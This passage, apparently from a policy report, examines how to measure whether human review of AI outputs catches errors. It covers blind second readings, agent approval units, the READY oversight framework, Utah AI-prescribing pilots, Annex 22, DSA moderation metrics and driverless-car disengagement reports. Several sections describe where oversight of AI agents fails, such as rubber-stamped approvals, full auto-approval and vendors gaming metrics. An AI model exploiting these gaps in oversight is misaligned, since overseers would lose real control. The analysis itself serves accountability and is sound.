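When a second reader disagrees with the AI, either could be wrong. The hospital's AI makes 200 errors on the 8,000 scans it answers, and staff working alone would make 300. If their errors are unrelated, a blind second reading of 400 of these scans would produce about 24 disagreements, and the AI would be wrong in nine or ten of them. A third expert or a later test would have to settle each disagreement. The method also misses cases where both are wrong, which will be more common if the same scans are hard for both.

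Suppose the hospital found over several months that readers who hadn't seen the AI's answer were right on 60% of the scans it got wrong, while reviewers who had seen it corrected only 20%. The difference would probably be due to seeing the AI's answer or to how quickly reviewers checked it.

**Review time and logs** can be collected for every case without knowing the right answer, but they are hard to interpret. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading. Typing speed and cursor distance made no difference, and eye movements and heart rate weren't reliable signs either. Software that scores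 reviewers by their activity could therefore rank a careful reader below a careless one.

Logs are more useful for disproving an employer's claims about what reviewers did than for confirming them. After the deferred scans, the hospital's staff have 33 hours left each month for 8,000 readings, or about 15 seconds each. A proper reading takes five minutes, so we can tell without measuring a catch rate that the staff aren't giving every scan a proper second reading. Requiring each review to last at least a minute wouldn't prove that they were, since anyone can leave a window open without reading the scan.

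The test a deployer needs depends on what it expects of its reviewers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the AI reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and doing better together than either would alone. A hospital that promises only that staff will take over deferred scans needs to measure errors on those scans. If it also says that staff catch the AI's mistakes, it needs planted errors or a blind second reading. To claim that staff and the AI perform better together than either does alone, it needs to compare their joint performance with that of staff alone and the AI alone.

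### The case that oversight rules give false assurance

Some critics think human oversight has a more basic problem than a lack of measurement. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't do what most of them require. Permission to override an algorithm does little good if people override the wrong cases. Green also argued that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt faulty algorithms, because officials and the public feel protected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to prevent it.

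Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review both. In comments reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he also gave a practical reason to doubt such oversight, which is that reviewers have many cases and little time.

Experiments support part of this critique. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

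The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One team had used the same experimental design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
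| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review is least reliable where the AI is much better at the task than the reviewer, and such cases may become more common as AI improves.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. A buyer can't learn from such experiments whether the person adds anything. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, and results varied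 greatly between experiments.

Human oversight may still be useful despite these averages. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, whereas the hospital divides the work. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI had separate parts of the task, although the comparison was exploratory and the experiments may have differed in other ways. Average accuracy also barely reflects the value of a reviewer who adds a few small mistakes but prevents a rare disaster.

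The evidence counts against requiring a person to approve every output if nobody checks what the approvals achieve. Where the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, this requirement could increase errors while giving everyone the impression of safety.

### Can training, better screens and more time help?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that poor results are a reason to improve it. Chatrath and colleagues take a similar view in their framework for AI agents, which treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state openly as an assumption. A deployer that knows how often its reviewers catch mistakes can test which changes raise that rate.

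Some evidence suggests that training helps. After participants in the programming experiment had seen their results, they checked about as often as before, but they targeted their checks better and were more likely to recognise a defect. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, withholding predictions raised the miss rate by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, but by only two among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

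The benefits may not last. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These are small numbers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how judges in Kentucky similarly adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old habits. A good test result straight after training is therefore weak evidence of how reviewers will perform over the following year.

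*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A vendor could truthfully advertise such gains in speed and confidence even if reviewers caught no more mistakes, so a buyer should ask what share of mistakes reviewers caught before and after the interface changed.

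Working conditions matter too. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers regularly do the work without AI to keep up their skills, and that nobody who benefits from approving outputs should review them. These precautions are sensible, but there is less evidence on how many more errors they would catch. Writing about public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note that research doesn't yet show which kinds of oversight work or what training reviewers need, and they advise agencies to monitor whatever approach they choose.

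The reply to Green is therefore plausible but unproven in everyday use, since the clearest improvement comes from a laboratory study of 36 people writing code. Both sides want evidence that oversight works, which is much of Green's argument, and they differ mainly over whether an agency should have to produce it before adopting the system. Requiring the evidence first, as Green proposes, seems right where a mistake is hard to undo, and planting errors makes an early test practical.

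If the catch rate stays low, the deployer may have a better use for its reviewers' time. In the example, hospital staff have 33 hours left each month. They can use those hours to glance at all 8,000 readings, which removes 40 errors and adds 30, or to do the random check of 400 scans, which would find fewer of the AI's errors but let the hospital estimate how many there are.

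## What should be reported when the AI acts and asks for approval only sometimes?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses most of them itself. A coding agent, for example, may read files, edit them, run tests and publish the result, but stop for a person at only some of these points. The figures described so far require separate cases, each with one output that someone accepts, changes or takes over. With an agent, a "case" could be a single step, a turn (the work between one start and the next stop), a whole task, or a session in which the user sets several tasks.

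### Why the unit matters

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and a task takes 50 steps. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a task contains at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

A seller could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, measured per step, for an agent that makes a mistake in about two out of five tasks. To complete 95% of these tasks without a mistake, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

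A buyer can't work out the task error rate from the step error rate, because mistakes are rarely independent and agents can repair them before they finish a task. In 1,000 tasks of 50 steps each, a 1% step error rate means 500 wrong steps. Half of the tasks contain a mistake if each wrong step falls in a different task, but only 1% do if an early misunderstanding spoils every step of ten tasks. The provider therefore has to measure both rates, state the unit beside each, and give the usual number of steps per task.

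The unit also determines how much evidence a test provides. Under the rules Chatrath and colleagues set for their READY framework, repeated runs of one task don't count as new cases, and tasks from the same patient or customer stay together in the analysis. If an agent completes 100 tasks ten times each, the test includes 1,000 runs but covers only 100 tasks.

### What takes the place of deferral

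An agent can involve a person in several ways, and each needs its own count:

| Event | Who starts it | Usual unit | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for approval | The agent, or a rule in the software | Step | Whether the person read the request before agreeing |
| Question to the user | The agent | Turn | Whether the agent asked when it needed to |
| Interruption | The user | Turn | Whether the agent was making a mistake |
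| Escalation to another person | The agent, or a fixed rule | Task | Whether that person did better |

The number of approval requests can change while the risk stays the same. An agent that asks for one approval of a 50-step plan instead of 50 separate approvals makes 98% fewer requests but takes the same actions. A report should therefore state what one approval covers.

### What usage data can show about attention

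Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and others from agents customers had built on its models. For the customers' agents, the paper analysed individual tool calls, each a single use of a tool, such as a search or a file edit.

| Measure | Unit | Result |
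|---|---|---|
| Claude Code runs with full automatic approval | Session | About 20% for newer users, over 40% for users with 750 sessions |
| User interrupts Claude Code | Turn | 5% for newer users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| A person is involved in some way (customers' agents) | Tool call | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones |
| Action appears irreversible (customers' agents) | Tool call | 0.8% |

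Anthropic interprets the first two results to mean that, as users gain experience, they switch from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more input anyway.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it, so a rising interruption rate doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

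The figures for human involvement are probably too high. Claude classified the tool calls, and when Anthropic checked a sample by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none. The figure for irreversible actions can make them seem too rare, because it is a share of tool calls rather than tasks. If such actions were spread evenly, a third of tasks with 50 tool calls would include at least one. They may instead be concentrated in certain agents, such as those that email customers, so a buyer should ask what share of tasks includes one.

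An approval rate, like an override rate, doesn't show whether the person refused the right requests. If a careful person would refuse 20 of an agent's 1,000 requests, a reviewer who refuses those 20 and one who refuses 20 at random both have an approval rate of 98%, but the random reviewer would, on average, stop less than one of the 20 bad actions. The software developer Simon Willison calls the underlying problem "confirmation fatigue" and doubts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will make agents safe.

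Approval data can still show that a check did not happen. If a session ran with full automatic approval, nobody approved its actions in advance, so the deployer can't count approval as a safeguard for that session. The deployer could test whether reviewers pay attention when they approve actions by planting some requests that reviewers should refuse.

Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its doubts about constant approval fit the evidence on rubber-stamping. The case for monitoring is weaker because the study didn't measure how many mistakes users caught. Most of the study's evidence also comes from software, where people can test the result. Anthropic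 acknowledges that checking an agent's work in other fields may take as much expertise as doing it.

### How READY chooses the amount of checking

READY, published in September 2026, treats the amount of human review as something to calculate. The deployer sets a reliability target, and the method looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets it. In the simplest version, the policy is a confidence threshold for finished tasks, and READY chooses the one that minimises

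cost per case = *k*ₐ + *k*ₕ(1 − *c*)

while keeping

*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h* ≥ *Y*

As before, *c* is coverage, *a* is the agent's accuracy on the cases it handles alone, and *h* is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. The cost of running the agent is *k*ₐ, the cost of one review is *k*ₕ, and the target is *Y*. If these costs are fixed, the cheapest policy is the one with the least review.

Chatrath and colleagues split their 750 clinical audits in half. They used the first half to choose a threshold for each of the 16 agents, aiming five percentage points above the 76% target, then applied those thresholds unchanged to the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower 95% confidence limit for combined accuracy was at least 76%. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies qualified with the five-point margin and 46% without it, because a threshold tends to look better on the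 cases used to choose it than on new ones.

Fifteen agents qualified at 76%. Of these, GPT-5.5 needed the least human review, at 21.3% of cases. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to people and had an estimated combined accuracy of 76.2%, but it did not qualify because the lower limit of that estimate was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a person. It stated only five confidence levels, which left few thresholds to choose from.

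All these results assume that reviewers get 90% of their cases right. Chatrath and colleagues also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each agent would still qualify: 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A hospital whose reviewers are right 75% of the time could use the Sonnet policy but neither of the others. Providers should publish this minimum so that deployers can compare it with their own reviewers' accuracy.

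Using a single accuracy figure for reviewers is still a strong assumption. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' accuracy may change with the threshold, because a different threshold sends them a different mix of cases. Automation bias could also lower their accuracy if they see the agent's verdict first.

The assumption also limits what the test can show about stricter targets. At a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of cases to people. This largely follows from the set-up, so it is weak evidence that strict targets rule out most automation. The five-point margin raises the 85% target to 90%, which is the accuracy assumed for reviewers, and the agents' own accepted answers were always less accurate than that. The looser 76% target would allow almost one audit in four to be wrong.

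A larger gap is that the clinical test covered only reviews of finished work. If a person refuses an agent's tenth step, the later steps change, and a saved run can't show what the agent would have done instead. Testing a policy of asking for approval during a task therefore requires running or simulating the agent with the interruptions included. READY allows for this, but the clinical test didn't include it, so buyers can't yet use the published results to decide how often an agent should ask.

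### Utah's acne pilot and the rule of three

In a Utah pilot run by the company Nolla Health, an AI issues initial prescriptions for acne, and physician review is relaxed in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the details. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, each day. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

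Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases. The true error rate could still be well above zero. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, we can ask which rate *p* would produce a clean run of *n* independent cases only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Finding no errors in 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and finding none in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6% (the "rule of three"). Over 10,000 prescriptions, those rates would mean 300 and 60 errors.

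The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share *H*, the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *H*):

| Cases with no error found | Reviewers catch all errors | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

A clean record is therefore weak evidence for reducing review if the reviewers were inattentive. This matters in a dispute over another Utah pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, partly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The department's case would be stronger if it knew how many wrong renewals those physicians catch.

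### What evidence should permit lighter checks?

Utah considers the AI's performance as well as the number of cases before reducing physician review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives stages for pilots like Nolla's that differ from those in the press report, with more physicians at first and less frequent checks later. In the first stage, two physicians approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact only once physicians and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that blocks a prescription, for instance because the patient is pregnant. Later, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

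Requiring no missed hard stops is sensible, but how much a perfect record shows depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only 15 of 300 patients should have, the true miss rate could be as high as about 18% even if the system missed none of them. The company could add simulated patients who should trigger a hard stop. It would need about 300 of them, with no misses, to lower that limit to 1%.

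The same reasoning supports a change Utah made to the Doctronic pilot. Originally, the AI could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, a clean record in any one group would have been compatible with an error rate as high as about 12%. With 250 per group, that upper limit is 1.2%.

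Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly figures for the prescription renewals the AI accepts and those it denies, including how often reviewers agree with each type of decision. The separation matters because a wrongly accepted renewal can injure a patient, while a wrongly denied one may only cause a delay. *Healthcare AI*, a state presentation to the medical board, reports that early reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a fairer benchmark than perfect agreement, but reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may agree with it too readily.

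If physicians review all prescriptions daily instead of approving each one in advance, an error can reach a patient, but they still see every case and can keep measuring the error rate. If they review only a sample, they lose much of that information. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, its error rate rises to 1%, and physicians check a random 10%. Even if they recognise every error they see, they have only a 63% chance of finding at least one in the first month. After three months the chance is 95%, but by then about 30 patients have received a wrong prescription. That may be acceptable for a mild acne cream but not for a heart drug.

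A regulator should set the highest tolerable error rate before the pilot starts, based on how serious and reversible the harm would be. It should also count every attempt at the pilot, because an AI with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without an error, and a 75% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. If the company changes the AI, the old record may no longer apply. The regulator should also be able to make checks stricter again. In Utah, for example, a severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back full physician review.

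For software agents, the evidence should come from the kind of action that the deployer wants to stop checking. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions without an error, and 80 of them are irreversible, close to the share in Anthropic's data. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate of 0.03% for all actions but almost 4% for the irreversible ones. This record might justify letting the agent edit draft files without approval, but it would be poor evidence for letting it send payments.

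## What happened where such figures are already reported?

Utah sets reporting terms separately for each pilot, while other fields have a common rule or guideline for everyone who does the same kind of work. California has collected something close to a deferral rate from companies testing driverless cars, and the EU requires online platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation. Medical researchers have checklists for reporting on AI, and makers of AI devices in the United States must meet labelling rules. A European draft for drug factories covers confidence scores and human review in the most detail, but regulators have not yet put it into practice.

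### Drug factories

*Annex 22* is a proposed addition on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice rules, which manufacturers must follow to sell medicines there. It would cover uses of AI that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a camera system that decides which vials to reject. PIC/S, an international body of drug-factory inspectorates, worked on the draft with inspectors at the European Medicines Agency.

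| Subject | What the draft asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test metrics | Measures that suit the task, for example the four counts, sensitivity, specificity or precision | Which of these the manufacturer uses |
| Acceptance criteria | Pass marks that an expert sets before the test, at least as high as the performance of the process the AI replaces | How to count cases the AI doesn't decide |
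| Confidence | A logged score for each test result, where applicable | Whether the scores are calibrated |
| "Undecided" results | A suitable threshold, and consideration of an "undecided" label when confidence is very low | How many results may be undecided, and how well people handle them |
| Human review | Records, and monitoring of the operator, if the AI only informs a person's decision and had less testing for that reason | What share of the AI's mistakes the operator should catch |

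The rule on acceptance criteria is the most useful of these, because a manufacturer can't follow it without first measuring how well its present process works. Many buyers of AI never measure theirs. The draft also asks manufacturers to record how often they have used each set of test data, and to justify leaving any of it out. Either would make it harder to repeat a test until the result looks good, which was possible in Ontario's test of AI scribes.

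But the "undecided" label could undermine the comparison. Suppose a test includes 1,000 defective vials, and the factory's inspectors would catch 900 of them, or 90%. The AI rejects 850, accepts 50 and marks 100 as undecided. If the manufacturer leaves out the undecided vials, the AI has caught 850 of the remaining 900, or 94%, and passes. If they count as failures, it has caught 85% and fails. How many defective vials reach patients also depends on the staff who inspect the undecided ones. If they catch 80 of the 100, the new process catches 93% of all defects. If they catch only 30, it catches 88%, which is worse than before, although the file could still report 94% for the AI.

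In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari explains that the clauses on human review let manufacturers test the AI less if they monitor the person as part of the process. Bhandari considers the monitoring harder, because most teams have more practice testing software than proving that people review consistently. But an operator who approves everything is also perfectly consistent, so the monitoring would need planted errors or second readings to be of much use.

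Bhandari gives an example from a client whose AI classified the risk of incidents in its factories. Staff approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the team later compared several months of results, it found that the AI had rated every incident at one site as medium or low risk, including some that should have been high. The AI had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it scored incidents low when words such as "sterile" were missing. This is one consultant's account and gives no counts, but it illustrates a kind of error that reviewers can't easily catch one case at a time. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

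Regulators can already act when nobody checks AI output. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a drug maker. According to *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, the company had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records, apparently without reviewing them. The company has since stopped making drugs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, reports a lawyer's view that the letter doesn't mean the agency opposes AI. An inspector doesn't need error rates to establish that no review happened, but judging whether a review was any good would take the kind of figures the draft only partly asks for.

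Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. By February, it had drawn about 1,300 comments and the European Medicines Agency expected to publish a final version by the end of the year, according to the agency's *Summary notes of the HMA-EMA group focused on AI* (2026). *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (European Medicines Agency, 2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission.

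The draft text may change a good deal. It rules out generative AI in critical work, along with any model that can give different outputs for the same input. In less critical work, it would allow generative AI if qualified people take responsibility for checking the output. Industry groups want more freedom, and the European Medicines Agency held a workshop in June and July 2026 on whether technical safeguards could make such models acceptable. The agency's *Good manufacturing practice* lists its questions to experts, which include how much human oversight would still be necessary and whether it would be enough. *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, from the industry body ISPE, includes the Brier score and measures of uncertainty among its key metrics. Adding a calibration measure would help fill one gap in the draft, but manufacturers would still need a separate measure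 of ranking to choose a good threshold.

### Online platforms

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Micro and small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Very large platforms must report twice a year and break the indicators down by official EU language, which matters because a system may work well in English but badly in Estonian.

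The law doesn't define the indicators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template, which requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system and to describe how they calculated the figures. This is an improvement, but requiring all three indicators "for automatically removed content" causes problems.

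Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 10,000 break its rules. Its AI removes 6,000 posts, 5,700 correctly and 300 wrongly, and misses 4,300 that break the rules. Users successfully appeal 60 of the wrong removals.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all posts | 995,400 ÷ 1,000,000 | 99.5% |
| Accuracy on removed posts | 5,700 ÷ 6,000 | 95% |
| Precision | 5,700 ÷ 6,000 | 95% |
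| Recall on all posts that break the rules | 5,700 ÷ 10,000 | 57% |
| Recall on removed posts | 5,700 ÷ 5,700 | 100% |
| Removals that no appeal has reversed | 5,940 ÷ 6,000 | 99% |

If platforms follow the template literally, accuracy equals precision and recall is always 100%, however much their AI misses. To report a meaningful recall, a platform has to look for misses among the posts it left up, and it may then publish 57% beside a competitor's 100%. The instructions list other rates, including the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, but only as examples of what platforms could describe in a text field.

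The template also handles human review poorly. Platforms must report how many measures they took "solely" by automated means and how many they didn't process by automated means. A post that an AI flags and a moderator then removes fits neither category well, even though this is the arrangement in which people are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. Information about the accuracy of human reviewers is optional.

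TikTok's reports show that published figures can be hard to interpret. According to Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions. For the first half of 2026, Drecksler (2026) reports about 104 million removals, 94.1% of them automated and unreviewed. If the earlier error rate of 2.4% still applied, more than two million of the automated removals would have been wrong.

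That estimate depends on which decisions TikTok checked. If it drew a random sample and had people judge each post afresh, 97.6% is a fair estimate of precision. If it mostly rechecked removals that users had complained about, the sample would contain more mistakes than usual and the true precision would be higher. If it assumed that removals were right unless somebody complained, the true precision would be lower, as in the last row of the example. None of these methods would show how many harmful posts TikTok missed.

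The totals are also hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025, barely a quarter of the figure a year later. But the report for the second half of 2025 counted comments for the first time, so they may account for much of the growth. Drecksler found that, over a longer period, the number of human moderators covering the EU fell by about 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. To find out whether errors rose as a result, a regulator would need error rates from before and after the cut, calculated in the same way and for the same kinds of content.

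DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* used Meta's published appeal figures to check whether a spike in Meta's enforcement came from removing innocent posts. If it did, more users might have appealed, but the number of appeals stayed level. The analysis therefore also looked at how appeals turned out, since 1,000 appeals with 300 successes suggest more mistakes than 1,000 appeals with 100. Appeals miss the errors that users never contest, so a platform that makes appeals difficult would look more accurate than one that makes them easy. Appeal figures also can't be compared directly with TikTok's rechecks.

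Companies also correct their reports. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) records that the company published its report for the second half of 2025 in February 2026 and replaced it in April. The EU's rules handle this well by requiring platforms to mark new versions, explain what they changed, and keep every version public for at least five years, so outsiders can see whether a correction altered an embarrassing figure.

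The duty remains in force in late 2026, and the largest platforms have used the common template since their reports on the second half of 2025. Smaller companies will publish their first full-year reports in the same format by the end of February 2027. The European Commission notes that people can now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, which is true at least for platforms that count the same types of content. Error rates aren't yet comparable, and the common template can make incompatible percentages look as if they were.

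### Driverless cars

In the mid-2010s, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began requiring companies testing autonomous cars to report "disengagements" each year. A disengagement occurred when the technology detected a failure and the car left autonomous mode, or when the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. The first is a deferral and the second is closer to an override, so a combined total doesn't show how often the car detected the problem itself.

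Google's first report listed 341 disengagements over 424,331 miles. It separated the 272 failures that the technology detected from the 69 cases in which drivers stepped in for safety. The 69 are more worrying because the car might have carried on if the driver had not stepped in. Google replayed such events in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them.

The count also depends heavily on judgement. Google's cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons that the company didn't have to report. Google, which wanted a low number, decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety.

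Apple's reported disengagement rate fell by a factor of about 6,000 when the company changed which disengagements it counted. In a letter to the DMV, Apple explained that it had counted almost every disengagement until June 2018, giving 76,557 in 24,604 miles, or about one every third of a mile. From July to November it counted only "important" ones and found 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The cars may have improved too, but it is impossible to tell from these figures by how much.

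Disengagement rates also depend on where the cars drive. Suppose a car disengages once every 1,000 miles in a city and once every 20,000 miles on motorways. A company that drives 8,000 miles in the city and 2,000 on motorways would expect one disengagement every 1,235 miles. With the distances reversed, it would expect one every 4,167 miles. The company could therefore more than triple its reported miles per disengagement just by changing its routes. A company that sends its cars to difficult places to find their weaknesses, which is a good reason to test them, would look worse.

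News outlets nevertheless turned the reports into league tables. For 2019, these were the figures for three of the leading companies:

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |

Baidu ranked first, but it had only six disengagements, so its 95% interval runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. Both competitors' results fall within that interval, so chance alone could explain the ranking even if all three had used the same definition on the same roads. Kyle Vogt of Cruise argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that miles per disengagement was a poor measure of whether a car was ready for the public. Cruise had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound.

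Publishing the ranking could also do harm. A test driver should take over whenever in doubt, and a company that wants a better ranking has a reason to discourage drivers from doing so. The same could happen in a hospital that judged an AI by how rarely it asked for help.

The reports still had some value. A company that kept its definition and routes constant could track its own progress, and the descriptions of individual failures were more informative than the totals. But companies had to report only on testing, not on commercial service under a deployment permit, so the reports covered less and less of what mattered as companies began carrying paying passengers.

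In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports on system failures that affect driving, and adding information about events such as cars becoming stuck. Failures would be a better target for a regulator than takeovers, which may only show that the driver was careful. However, the new counts would not be comparable with the old ones. Federal rules have separately required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. Crash counts come closer to measuring combined error, but crashes are rare enough that a small company needs years of driving to produce a reliable rate.

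### Medicine

Medical journals often ask authors to follow reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should contain. The guidelines set no pass marks and have no legal force of their own. Three of them are relevant to AI that works with people.

DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) is a reporting guideline for the first small studies of AI decision support with real patients. It goes furthest on how people use the AI. Authors should describe the users, how often they agreed with the AI, and why users departed from its advice. Authors should also report the rate, apparent causes and possible effects on patients of significant errors by the AI, the equipment or the users. A study that followed the guideline fully would give a hospital much of the information that an override rate leaves out.

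TRIPOD+AI (Collins and colleagues, 2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. It calls for authors to state how they assessed performance, including calibration, to give results with confidence intervals and for important groups of patients, and to say what expertise users will need. STARD-AI (Sounderajah and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It extends STARD 2015, which already called for a table of test results against the correct diagnoses and an explanation of how the authors handled inconclusive results. For an AI that defers, that explanation could show readers whether the accuracy figure leaves out the hardest scans.

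Compliance has been poor. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) examined 152 studies of prediction models built with machine learning and found that a typical study met only 39% of the requirements in TRIPOD, the earlier version of the guideline. Fewer than 6% fully reported the model's predictive performance. Plana and colleagues (2022) reviewed 41 randomised trials of machine learning in health care, and none met every requirement of CONSORT-AI, the corresponding guideline for trials. Thirty-eight of the 41 trials included no analysis of the AI's errors.

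Some of these studies began before the relevant AI guideline existed, so the reviews don't prove that guidelines fail, but they do show how little authors report when nobody requires it. Journals could require it with very little effort by refusing to review a paper without a completed checklist, though an editor would still have to verify that the paper contains the items checked off. Even a fully compliant paper can describe a bad system, such as one with terrible calibration.

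The FDA has more power over companies that sell AI devices, but what it requires depends on the device. Its rule for software that helps radiologists find and assess suspected cancers is among the stricter ones. The maker must test whether readers do better with the software than without it, and must also measure how the software performs alone. These tests cover all three arms of the trial a hospital would want. The labelling must name the intended users, describe situations in which the device may fail, and summarise the test results, including results for relevant types of case.

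Many AI devices face less specific rules. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that recommended giving users clearer information about performance and limitations, and included a sample "model card", a short standard summary of an AI model. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers.

Little public information is available about most AI medical devices. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the FDA's public summaries of about 1,000 devices on 17 points and found an average of 3.3. More than half of the summaries contained no performance metric. Companies may have given the FDA or their customers far more information, so these findings show only what is public. But a hospital comparing products before contacting sellers may have only the public summaries to use.

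### What a reporting rule has to settle

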